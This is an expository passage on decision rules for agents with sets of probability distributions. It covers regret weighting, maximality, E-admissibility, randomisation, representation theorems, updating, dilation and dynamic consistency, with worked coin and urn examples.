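If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax expected regret. If only one distribution has a positive weight, the rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility under that distribution. With other weights, the agent still judges each option by its largest weighted expected regret and does not average over the distributions, so the weights do not work as probabilities.

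After each observation, the agent multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten broken cakes falls to about 0.39. Carrying on now has a worst weighted regret of about 3,900, against 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on. Without weights it would still check, even after hearing that the first 990 cakes were intact, because one of the two original distributions would still give probability 1 to one broken cake and the other would still give probability 1 to ten.

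In the coin example, an agent that sees one head before choosing switches from C to A. Each distribution with chance p of heads gets weight p/0.7, so the worst weighted regret of A drops from 7 to about 3.6, while that of C stays at 5.5. Halpern and Leung recommend these weights only when the process behind the observations is stable, which rules out cases like the restocked urn.

### Rules that can permit several options

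Three other rules do not rank the options. They reject some and permit the rest.

*Interval dominance* rejects f if some g has L(g) > U(f), meaning that g's lowest expectation is higher than f's highest. It rejects D and permits A, B and C.

*Maximality* rejects f if some single g has E_p(g) > E_p(f) under every p in the set, or equivalently if L(g − f) > 0. It keeps option C, because A is better than C only when p is above 0.45 and B is better than C only when p is below 0.55. It also keeps A and B, since each is the best option at one end of the range.

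*E-admissibility* permits an option f if, under at least one p in the set, no option has a higher expected utility than f. A is best when p is at least 0.5, and B is best when p is at most 0.5. The better of the two always has an expected utility of at least 5, so C, at 4.5, is never best and is not E-admissible.

Maximality therefore permits C, while E-admissibility rules it out, and there is a reason for each verdict. Whatever the coin's bias, some other option is better than C. But the agent does not know which one, and if it guesses wrong, its expected utility could be as low as 3.

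Adding a ticket that pays 9 on heads and 0.2 on tails shows how maximality and interval dominance differ. The new ticket's expected utility ranges from 2.84 to 6.36, so interval dominance permits it. But A is better by at least 0.16 under every distribution in the set, so maximality rules the new ticket out. Interval dominance misses this because it compares only the ranges, which don't indicate that A and the new ticket do well under the same distributions.

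Interval dominance is useful mainly because it requires little computation. According to Troffaes, applying it to n options requires calculating 2n lower and upper expectations, compared with n² − n for maximality. For a thousand options, that is 2,000 calculations instead of 999,000, so interval dominance makes a good first filter.

### Which rules imply which?

The rules give these results in the example:

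| Rule | Selects |
|---|---|
| Maximin | C |
| Maximax | A, B |
| Hurwicz, α below 0.625 | A, B |
| Hurwicz, α above 0.625 | C |
| Minimax expected regret | C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C |
| Maximality | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | A, B |

Troffaes first discards any option that another option matches in every state and beats in at least one. Among the options that remain, he proves that

maximax ⇒ E-admissible ⇒ maximal ⇒ permitted by interval dominance,

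maximin ⇒ maximal.

A maximax choice f is E-admissible because no rival has a higher expectation under the distribution where f reaches its upper expectation. Every E-admissible option is maximal, since an option that is best under one distribution cannot have a lower expectation than the same rival under all of them. Interval dominance never rejects a maximal option, because if L(g) > U(f), then g has a higher expectation than f under every distribution, so f is not maximal.

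Every rule that ranks options picks a maximal one. If g beats f under every distribution, then L(g) > L(f), so maximin does not pick f. The same reasoning covers the Hurwicz rule and both versions of regret. But maximin, minimax regret and a cautious Hurwicz rule can all pick an option that is not E-admissible, as option C shows. This can happen only when there are at least three options, because maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two.

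The rules also respond differently when the credal set shrinks. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller set can rule out more options but can't restore any. If the agent learns that p is between 0.6 and 0.7, only A remains under these three rules. Maximin also selects A, although it rejected A when the set was larger.

### The value of tossing a coin

The coin toss that removed the unknown odds from Ellsberg's urn works here too. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, its expected utility is

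½ · 10p + ½ · 10(1 − p) = 5,

whatever p is. The agent still ends up with 10 or 0, so only the expected utility is guaranteed, but 5 is more than C offers under any distribution. If the toss counts as an option, C is no longer maximal and maximin picks the toss instead.

Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can randomise freely. Randomising can also make maximin look less pessimistic. The toss is one of the best options at p = 0.5, the most even distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, note that worst-case choices are often the same as those of a Bayesian with a maximally even prior.

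An agent with a credal set has a reason to choose between options by tossing a coin. An agent with a single distribution gains nothing from the toss, because its expected utility is an average of the options' expected utilities and can't exceed that of the better option. *Why Be Random?* (2019) describes the traditional view that an agent may break a tie in any way it likes, random or not. The economist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

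That reason disappears if nature can respond to the toss. Imagine an opponent who sees how the fair coin lands and then chooses the bent coin. If the toss selects A, the opponent picks a coin with p = 0.3, and if it selects B, one with p = 0.7. The agent's expected utility is 3 either way. In symbols, the two cases are

- nature cannot respond: min over p of [½E_p(A) + ½E_p(B)] = 5;
- nature can respond: ½ · min over p of E_p(A) + ½ · min over p of E_p(B) = 3.

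Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, associate the first formula with randomising after the state is settled and the second with randomising before. They argue that randomising before it is settled can even do harm. For example, someone who knows neither climate might toss a coin to decide whether to bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing. She will face unknown odds however the coin lands, and now has two cities to think about. In their model, an agent can narrow its credal set at a cost, but must choose one set to use for both bets.

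Whether one event can depend on another matters more than the order in which they happen. The bias of a coin that someone bent yesterday cannot depend on a toss today. Similarly, Grünwald and Halpern argue that when an agent plays against a bookie and sees some evidence before acting, the right choice depends on whether the bookie also knows the evidence when choosing the distribution.

Even with a fixed coin, the agent has to stick to the result. If the toss selects A and the agent then applies maximin again, it compares 3 for A with 4.5 for C and takes C. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that an agent who reconsiders like this may want to keep tossing forever.

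Their experiment tested whether people want the hedge. Participants could bet on white, with a 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow from an urn of unknown mix. Some could also have the experimenters toss a coin to choose between green and yellow, which wins with probability 50% whatever the mix. Without an explanation, 26% of this group chose the toss and 37% chose white, the worse bet. After a video explaining the hedge, 67% chose the toss, so many people evidently miss the hedge until someone explains it. Others saw both that video and one stressing that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed, and 55% of them chose the toss and 23% white. Among participants not offered the toss, 58% chose white after both videos and 45% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

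Not every agent can randomise. Health services often cannot randomise between treatments, so *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) leaves mixtures out of its analysis. C remains a serious option for an agent that cannot randomise. A retailer can randomise the range of products it offers, and *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) cites work on when this can raise its worst-case revenue.

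### What to do when several options remain

Critics object that an agent whose distributions disagree will be unable to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the credal set is meant to represent an agent with no grounds for comparing its options. This defends the model of belief, but the agent still has to act. It can do so by taking any option that maximality or E-admissibility permits. Picking arbitrarily is harmless in a single choice but can cause trouble over a sequence of bets.

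The agent can also apply a ranking rule to the remaining options, but the result depends on which rule it used to eliminate the others. If it applies maximin to the maximal options, it picks C, which guarantees 4.5. If it applies maximin to the E-admissible options, it can only pick A or B, which guarantee 3. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends fixing the rule before seeing any results. Otherwise an analyst could choose whichever rule gives the answer they want.

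A program can instead pass a shortlist to a person. Maximality may return every option, so Nakharutai and colleagues cap the list at k options. In one version of their method, the agent picks an option from the list, an opponent picks one from outside it, and the best list minimizes the agent's worst regret. In the coin example, the best list of one is C, with regret 2.5, but the best list of two is A and B, with regret 1.5. Adding options one at a time therefore doesn't always produce the best list. The best list of one always contains a maximal option, but a longer list may include options that are not maximal.

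Caution can also reduce an agent's winnings. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulated nine decision rules for agents with sets of priors and compared them with a standard Bayesian who started from a flat prior. In each of 1,000 games, the players saw four more tosses of a coin and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at randomly chosen odds. The coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. No imprecise player did better than the Bayesian at any of these biases, and all did worse when the bias was strong. They changed their beliefs more slowly, so they more often bet wrongly or passed up bets that the Bayesian won. Abstaining did not protect them from ending with a net loss, because they had fewer early winnings to absorb later losses. The simulated coin had a fixed bias and independent tosses, as the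 Bayesian assumed, so the simulation did not test how the rules compare when that assumption is false.

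## Which axioms lead to which decision rule?

A *representation theorem* shows what an agent commits itself to by following a decision rule in every choice it could face, which helps in judging the rule. The theorem lists conditions on preferences, called axioms, and proves that an agent's preferences satisfy them exactly when some utility function and some credal set (or a similar object) reproduce those preferences under the rule. Savage's theorem does this for expected utility. Most theorems for the other rules start from a simpler version that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, and weaken one or two of its axioms.

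### The independence axiom

In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, an option assigns each state a lottery with known chances instead of a fixed outcome. This makes it possible to mix options. In every state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives the lottery from f with chance α and the lottery from g with chance 1 − α, as if someone tossed a weighted coin after the state was settled. Write f ≿ g if the agent likes f at least as much as g. The *independence axiom* requires that

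f ≿ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≿ αg + (1 − α)h,

for every option h and every α strictly between 0 and 1. The idea is that the agent gets h with the same chance either way, so h should not affect the comparison. Suppose the agent's preferences are also complete (it can rank any two options), transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. It then maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

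Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the problem with ignoring h. The table gives the chance of winning the prize after each colour is drawn, where λ is the unknown probability of black.

| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 | λ |
| half red, half yellow | ½ | 0 | ½ | (1 − λ)/2 |
| half black, half yellow | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1/3 |

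Under independence, anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer the red–yellow mixture to the black–yellow one. These mixtures are equivalent to a 50% chance at Ellsberg's bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, respectively, and many people prefer black-or-yellow. They have a good reason, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so adding yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red. Ellsberg's preferences therefore violate independence as well as Savage's sure-thing principle. *Objective Imprecise Probabilistic Information, Second Order Beliefs and Ambiguity Aversion* (Giraud, 2005) credits this observation to David Schmeidler.

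### Maximin

A constant option, which gives the same lottery in every state, cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, therefore required independence only when h is constant, and called this *certainty-independence*. They added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*: if the agent likes f and g equally, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. Together with Anscombe and Aumann's other axioms, these hold exactly when there is a credal set C such that

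f ≿ g if and only if min over p in C of E_p(f) ≥ min over p in C of E_p(g).

The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. Economists usually date the theorem to its journal version of 1989.

The proof recovers the rules for coherent buying prices. Let I(f) be the utility of the constant option that the agent likes as much as f. Certainty-independence implies that multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies I by the same number, and that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to I. If I(f) = I(g), uncertainty aversion implies that the half-and-half mixture is worth at least I(f), so I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g). If the two values differ, adding a constant to the worse option makes them equal, and the same inequality follows. The function I therefore has all the properties of a coherent lower prevision, which is the lower expectation of exactly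 one credal set.

Maximin's pessimism comes entirely from the uncertainty aversion axiom. If the agent never liked mixtures better than their parts, the same proof would lead to maximax. Hill doubts that uncertainty aversion fits everyone, because people tend to prefer the urn of unknown mix when it may hold ten colours instead of two. The Hurwicz rule does not need the axiom, so it can represent these preferences. The lotteries are only a convenience, since Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derived maximin for Savage's kind of options, which contain no lotteries.

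### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, kept more of the independence axiom. Two options are *comonotonic* if they never rank two states in opposite orders, so that neither pays well exactly where the other pays badly. Schmeidler required independence whenever f, g and h are all comonotonic with one another. An agent that satisfies this axiom and the standard ones has a capacity ν, which need not be additive, and ranks options by their *Choquet expected utility*. If an option's payoffs in descending order are x₁, …, xₙ, and xₙ₊₁ = 0, this is

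Σ ν(the payoff is at least xᵢ) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁).

The football fan gives each result a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The capacity here is the lower probability, which is 0.2 for a win and 0.5 for "win or draw". League points of 3, 1 and 0 are therefore worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, where 2 is the gain from a draw to a win and 1 is the gain from a loss to a draw. Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its result would give absurd answers, because an option paying 1 after a win, 1.01 after a draw and 1.02 after a loss would be worth about 0.61, less than a sure payment of 1, even though it never pays less than 1.

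The formula uses only the values of events, so it cannot describe the other fan, who has the same lower probabilities but a smaller credal set and would pay 1.1 for the league points. The points are equivalent to two tickets on a win and one on "win or draw". These tickets are comonotonic, and priced separately they are worth a total of 0.9 to this fan too. But the worst distribution for a win is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the worst for "win or draw" is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Since no single distribution is worst for both, the tickets are worth more to this fan together, as a hedge between distributions, even though they provide no hedge between states. This fan therefore satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms but violates Schmeidler's.

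If the capacity ν is *convex*, meaning that ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B, then Choquet expected utility equals maximin expected utility over all the distributions that give every event at least its capacity. Belief functions are convex capacities.

### Unanimity

Another response to Ellsberg's urn is to keep independence in full and drop completeness. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, showed that the agent then has a closed convex set C of distributions and

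prefers f to g exactly when E_p(f) > E_p(g) for every p in C.

Maximality is based on this comparison. The comparison leaves red and black unranked, so it does not predict Ellsberg's pattern without a further assumption. Bewley assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. He grants that rationality does not require inertia, and argues only that the two are compatible.

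Part of Bewley's motivation was that people who disagree rarely bet with each other. If two agents with precise probabilities disagree about how likely an event is, some bet on it looks favourable to both. Bewley's agents bet with each other only if one agent's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest.

Maximin does not always produce this reluctance. Suppose an agent already holds option A from the bent-coin example, which pays 10 on heads, and the probability p of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can buy a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 on tails. A maximin agent buys it, because its lower expected utility rises from 3 to 3.1. It behaves like a precise agent that is sure p is 0.3, although at p = 0.7 the ticket loses 0.3 on average. Bewley's agent declines because the ticket gains on average under some of its distributions and loses under others.

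### Penalties and second-order distributions

*Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini characterised in 2006, replace the credal set with a penalty c(p) that grows as p becomes less plausible. The value of an option is

min over all p of [ E_p(f) + c(p) ].

The penalty resembles Dalrymple's scores for beliefs, except that it must be convex and some distribution must have a penalty of 0. If c is 0 on a credal set and infinite elsewhere, the rule is maximin. *Multiplier preferences*, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought from control theory into economics, use c(p) = λD(p‖q), where q is the agent's best guess, D is relative entropy and a larger λ means more trust in q. The value then simplifies to

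−λ log E_q[ exp(−f/λ) ].

These preferences satisfy only *weak certainty-independence*. When two options are mixed with the same constant in the same proportions, replacing that constant with another cannot change their ranking, but changing the proportions can. Suppose q is a fair coin and λ = 10. Option A is worth 3.8, so the agent chooses option C, a sure 4.5. If we divide all payoffs by ten, A is worth 0.49 and C only 0.45, so the agent chooses A. Under maximin, scaling the payoffs cannot change the choice.

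Hill thinks that stakes should matter because a decision with higher stakes should rest on probability judgements the agent is more confident of. The penalty does not express this reason. Hill represents the agent's beliefs by a nested family of credal sets. Larger sets keep only the judgements held with more confidence, and decisions with higher stakes use larger sets. The agent may therefore rely on a hunch about the urn to decide a small bet but not a large one.

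The *smooth model* of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) instead puts a second-order distribution μ over the possible distributions. The value of an option is

Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p(f)),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent in effect averages the distributions into one and cannot have Ellsberg's preferences. If φ is concave, it dislikes options whose expected utility depends heavily on p. Suppose μ gives equal weight to p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 for the bent coin. Option A's expected utility is then 3 or 7, and A is worth as much as a sure 5 if φ is linear, 4.8 if φ(x) = √x, and 4.2 if φ(x) = −1/x. Only the last of these agents prefers the sure 4.5, although all three have the same μ.

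The table compares what each rule keeps. The last column assumes that payoffs are in utility.

| Rule | Ranks every pair | Independence holds when mixing with | Stakes can reverse a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | any option | no |
| Maximin | yes | constants | no |
| Choquet | yes | comonotonic options | no |
| Unanimity | no | any option | no |
| Variational | yes | constants, in fixed proportions | yes |
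| Smooth | yes | constants, if f and g are constant too | yes |

The smooth model separates belief (μ) from attitude (φ), which makes it popular with economists. But its axioms derive μ from preferences over bets on which distribution is correct, and Giraud objects that real decision problems do not contain such bets. The model also brings back the problem of finding even-handed weights for the urn's possible compositions.

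### Unanimity and maximin in one agent

Unanimity leaves gaps, and maximin fills them. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, gave one agent both relations. A choice is *objectively rational* if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation, ≿*, may be incomplete, but the subjective relation, ≿, must rank everything because the agent has to choose. Two axioms connect them:

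- *Consistency*: if f ≿* g, then f ≿ g.
- *Caution*: if f ≿* x does not hold for a constant option x, then x ≿ f.

Given standard conditions on each relation, the objective relation is unanimity over a credal set and the subjective relation is maximin over the same set. For example, option A has an expectation of at least 3 under every distribution, so by consistency the agent ranks it at least as high as any sure payment of 3 or less. For any sure payment above 3, at least one distribution gives A a lower expectation than the payment, so by caution the agent takes the payment. The agent therefore values A at exactly 3, its lower expectation.

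This is a neater argument for maximin than uncertainty aversion provides, but it depends almost entirely on caution. If the agent instead took the uncertain option unless the sure payment was at least as good under every distribution, A would be worth 7 and the rule would be maximax. Inertia is another way to settle cases where the distributions rank the options differently, and it favours what the agent already has rather than the certain option.

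### Information or attitude?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a credal set from preferences without reference to the agent's information. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) make that information explicit by having the agent rank pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is a set of distributions that the agent knows to include the true one. Under axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the agent applies maximin to a set S(P) that depends on P. Two further axioms require the agent to accept a precise distribution when given one and to follow any ranking on which all members of P agree. Together, these two axioms ensure that S(P) lies inside P.

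More axioms lead to a specific formula. The agent shrinks P towards a central point s(P), called the Steiner point, and values f at

ε · (min over p in P of E_p(f)) + (1 − ε) · E_s(P)(f).

The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to imprecision. In the three-colour urn, the centre gives black probability 1/3, so a bet on black is worth (1 − ε)/3. With ε = 0.3, the probability of black in the selected set ranges from 21/90 to 39/90. A person with ε = 1 who has been told that the urn holds between 21 and 39 black balls uses the same set. The two people therefore make the same choices about this urn, even though the second is better informed and as averse to imprecision as the model allows.

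Telling them apart requires changing the information and seeing how the choices change. The formula also explains why few people would rather bet on drawing black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred than from an urn whose mix is completely unknown. The bet on the unknown urn is worth (1 − ε)/2, which is above 0.01 whenever ε is below 0.98.

The set in the theorem therefore does not record the agent's information, and calling it the agent's belief is an interpretation that goes beyond the axioms. This matters when one group provides the facts and another provides the values. In Hill's example of climate policy, a set of distributions from the experts could contain their tolerance for uncertainty as well as their findings. It also matters for learning, because evidence should change P but has no obvious bearing on ε. Separating P from ε works best in laboratories, where an experimenter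 can state P, but nobody supplies such a set for an event like snow in London some years from now.

### When the agent distrusts its whole set

Both P and the usual reading of a credal set assume that the truth lies inside. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, dropped this assumption. Their agent has a set Q of *structured models*, such as rival climate models, and suspects that all of them are wrong. It also considers every other distribution, with a penalty for distance from the nearest structured model:

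V(f) = min over all p of [ E_p(f) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ].

With the relative-entropy penalty, this is the lowest multiplier value over the models in Q. Suppose Q contains every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 and λ = 10. Option A's value is then 2.1, down from 3 under maximin. The minimum occurs at a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.14, well outside Q. A's expected utility under that distribution is 1.36, and the penalty adds 0.74. As λ grows, the agent trusts its models more, and V approaches the maximin value over Q.

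The derivation again uses consistency and caution, with an objective relation that already allows for error in each model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, given their other axioms, an agent that satisfies certainty-independence must apply maximin to Q as if one of the models were correct. So an agent that worries about misspecification must give up certainty-independence and let the size of the stakes affect its choices.

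This protection against wrong probabilities covers only events to which at least one structured model gives positive probability. One of the axioms makes the agent indifferent between options that differ only in states to which every structured model gives probability 0. If no model allows the coin to land on its edge, the agent ignores what would happen if it did.

### What the theorems show about rationality

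A representation theorem shows that following a rule is equivalent to satisfying certain axioms, so it cannot make the rule more reasonable than the axioms. Someone who finds maximin too cautious can take the theorem as a reason to reject uncertainty aversion. The theorem shows which axioms are in dispute when people disagree about the rule. It does not show that an agent has a credal set in mind, only that its preferences are those of an agent that does.

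The dispute over completeness is partly about what "rational" means. Bewley distinguishes two meanings. A rational person may be someone who acts as well as they can on the preferences they have, or someone who has a preference behind everything they do. Only the second meaning requires completeness, and Bewley sees no good argument for it when probabilities are unknown. A person who cannot rank two careers and picks one has not failed to pursue any goal. Maximin's defenders can reply that the person still had to pick, and that a rule for such cases is better than none.

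According to Hill, few people object to the rankings that unanimity does provide, but they disagree about what to do when it doesn't rank the options. Maximin violates the sure-thing principle and unanimity violates completeness, and critics of these rules argue that either violation leads to bad results when an agent makes several choices in a row. Hill calls this the main dispute between Bayesians and their critics, but adds that any such weakness has to be set against the benefit of letting the weight of evidence affect choice.

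## How should a set of distributions change with evidence?

A precise agent that learns an event E applies Bayes' rule, which replaces the probability of each event A with p(A and E)/p(E). The obvious extension to a credal set C is to do the same to every member. *Prior-by-prior updating* replaces C with

C_E = { p(· given E) : p in C and p(E) > 0 }.

For example, the football fan who assigns probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5 to a win, a draw and a loss might hear that the match was not a draw. Under the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the probability of a win becomes 2/7, and under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it becomes 5/7. The range for a win rises to between about 0.29 and 0.71, which seems right, though some of the rule's other results are harder to accept.

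### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and also the bent coin, whose chance of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. They tell you only whether the two coins match. Before you hear the answer, every distribution in your set gives the fair coin probability 1/2 of having landed heads. The coins match with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = 1/2, so

- if they match, the fair coin landed heads with probability ½p / ½ = p;
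- if they differ, it landed heads with probability 1 − p.

Either way, the exact probability of 1/2 becomes a range from 0.3 to 0.7. This widening is called *dilation*. In a version by the philosopher Roger White, a claim you know nothing about replaces the bent coin, and the resulting range is from 0 to 1.

White objects that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 whatever you hear, it should be 0 to 1 already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two answers lead to the same interval but to different credal sets. Suppose you bet on heads for the fair coin and tails for the bent one. If you hear that the coins match, you know that exactly one bet wins. If you hear that they differ, you know that the bets either both win or both lose. The answer also changes the probability of heads for the fair coin under every distribution except p = 0.5. A match makes heads more likely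 if p is 0.7 and less likely if p is 0.3, and you do not know which applies.

This explains the belief, but a maximin agent may still pay to avoid information. Suppose it holds a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin landed heads. It values the bet at 5 before hearing the answer, but at only 3 after hearing either answer. If it can later swap the bet for a sure 4.5, it will do so if it has heard the answer but not otherwise, so it would pay up to 0.5 now not to hear the answer. A precise agent would never pay to avoid free information, because such information cannot lower its expected utility, as I. J. Good showed in 1967.

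### Inertia

Now suppose a coin lands heads with chance either 0.9 or 0.1, and you see three heads in a row. If a distribution gave probability q to the 0.9 coin, it now gives

0.729q / (0.729q + 0.001(1 − q)).

This is 0 when q = 0, 1 when q = 1, and takes every value in between. So an agent whose set included every q from 0 to 1 still has a range of 0 to 1, and more tosses would not narrow it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It also occurs when balls are drawn with replacement from Ellsberg's urn. If the agent's set includes, for each possible mix, a prior that is certain of that mix, ten thousand draws rule out little more than the urns with no black or no yellow balls. The range for black shrinks towards a point if every prior in the set gives each possible mix at least some fixed positive weight.

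Peter Walley accepted inertia as the natural result of claiming complete ignorance, and recommended sets that are almost as wide as possible. With q between 0.01 and 0.99, three heads raise the lower probability of the 0.9 coin to 0.88. But if the lower bound on q is 0.0001, the same three heads raise it to only 0.07. How fast the agent learns depends on how close that bound is to 0, and an agent that knows nothing has no grounds for choosing it.

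Other updating rules avoid inertia by using the evidence to judge the distributions. *Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and conditions those. This is too extreme in the coin example, where a single head leaves only q = 1. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, argues instead for belief functions, which agents update by Dempster's rule. To combine two pieces of evidence, the rule multiplies the masses they put on each pair of sets and assigns the product to the sets' overlap. It then discards any mass from pairs that don't overlap and rescales the rest. An agent with no evidence puts mass 1 on "guilty or innocent". If two independent witnesses each put 0.6 on "guilty" and leave the rest uncommitted, belief in guilt rises to 0.6 after the first witness and 0.84 after the second. Dempster's rule also keeps your belief that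 the fair coin landed heads at 1/2 when you learn that it landed the same way as the bent one.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that the same evidence can widen a range of probabilities under one rule and narrow it under another, using Dempster's rule and a relative of it, the geometric rule. They attribute such results to a conflict between a rule's assumptions and what the model leaves open, and conclude that one must judge case by case whether a rule suits the information.

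### The three-colour urn over time

Ellsberg's urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the credal set contains (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) for every λ from 0 to 2/3. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is not, you choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. If it is yellow, you make no choice, and you get nothing in one version of the problem and the prize in the other.

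You can plan whether to bet on red or black before you learn whether the ball is yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the two plans are Ellsberg's bets on red and on black. If yellow pays the prize, they are his bets on red-or-yellow and on black-or-yellow. Once you learn that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + λ), where λ is the prior probability of black. This ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

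| When you compare them | Lower probability of winning with red | With black | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 0 | red |
| In advance, yellow pays the prize | 1/3 | 2/3 | black |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 | red |

When yellow pays the prize, the agent plans to bet on black but then bets on red. It follows the plan it valued at 1/3 instead of the one it valued at 2/3. This violates *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out.

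The reversal happens because the worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls but sixty yellow ones, which make it a good urn for the plan as a whole. After the announcement, the agent still counts the missing black balls against the bet but no longer counts the yellow balls in the plan's favour.

A precise agent cannot reverse itself like this. Under a single distribution, a plan's expected utility is

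P(not yellow) · EU(bet, given not yellow) + P(yellow) · u(payoff on yellow),

and the last term is the same for both plans. Whichever bet is better after the announcement was therefore part of the better plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call this the main justification for Bayes' rule, since no other way of updating a single distribution keeps every plan intact.

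Replacing prior-by-prior updating with maximum likelihood changes when the agent reverses its plan, but doesn't prevent the reversal. Maximum likelihood keeps the distribution that makes "not yellow" most probable, which is the one with no yellow balls. That distribution gives black 2/3 and red 1/3, and Dempster's rule gives the same probabilities. An agent using either rule bets on black after the announcement, which fits its plan when yellow pays the prize but reverses it when yellow pays nothing.

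### Why no updating rule escapes

Hanany and Klibanoff's urn example shows that the trouble does not come from any particular rule. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the two versions of the problem offer exactly the same bets. An agent that ignores what would have happened on yellow must therefore choose the same colour in both. If it also keeps to its plans, it must have planned the same colour in both. But Ellsberg's preferences are red when yellow pays nothing and black when yellow pays the prize. No agent can combine

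- Ellsberg's preferences,
- dynamic consistency, and
- *consequentialism*, which means ignoring branches that did not happen.

Any two of these are compatible. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had people choose before and after a signal about a three-colour urn. Consistent with this compatibility, most of those who were neutral towards unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that the three no longer conflict under a better definition. Most researchers accept the standard definition and ask which of the three to give up.

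### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Their agent satisfies a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin at every point in time. It is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates prior by prior and its credal set is *rectangular*, meaning that combining any of the set's one-step beliefs with any of its later conditional beliefs gives a distribution that is also in the set. The agent can then work backwards from the end of a problem, taking the worst case at each step, and get the same value as it would by taking the worst case over whole distributions at the start.

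The urn's set is not rectangular. The one-step belief is the probability that the ball is not yellow, and the later belief is the probability of red given that it is not. In the original set, the same λ determines both. A rectangular set has to allow a different λ for each, so the probability of red becomes

(1/3 + λ₁) · (1/3)/(1/3 + λ₂), with λ₁ and λ₂ both anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2/3, this is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. In the resulting distribution, (1/9, 2/9, 2/3), the share of yellow balls comes from an urn with no black balls, and the ratio of red to black comes from an urn with no yellow balls. The distribution describes an urn with 10 red balls, although the agent knows that there are 30. If the values of λ₁ and λ₂ are swapped, red has probability 1.

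The enlarged set makes the agent consistent by changing its plan. The lower probability of black-or-yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of red-or-yellow stays at 1/3, so the agent now plans to bet on red in both versions and follows that plan, but it no longer has Ellsberg's preferences. Epstein and Schneider use a milder example in which the probability of black starts between 1/6 and 1/2, and enlarging the set lets the probability of red fall to 1/5. They acknowledge that this also reverses the intuitive ranking, and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

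They reply that the set representing an agent's preferences can be larger than the set of distributions it thinks possible, because preferences also reflect the agent's backward reasoning. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* develops this idea for agents that receive a set of distributions as objective information. Such an agent may have to use priors outside that set, but under suitable axioms it uses none outside the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This reply is a reasonable account of the mathematics, but it gives up the idea that a credal set contains only the distributions the evidence allows.

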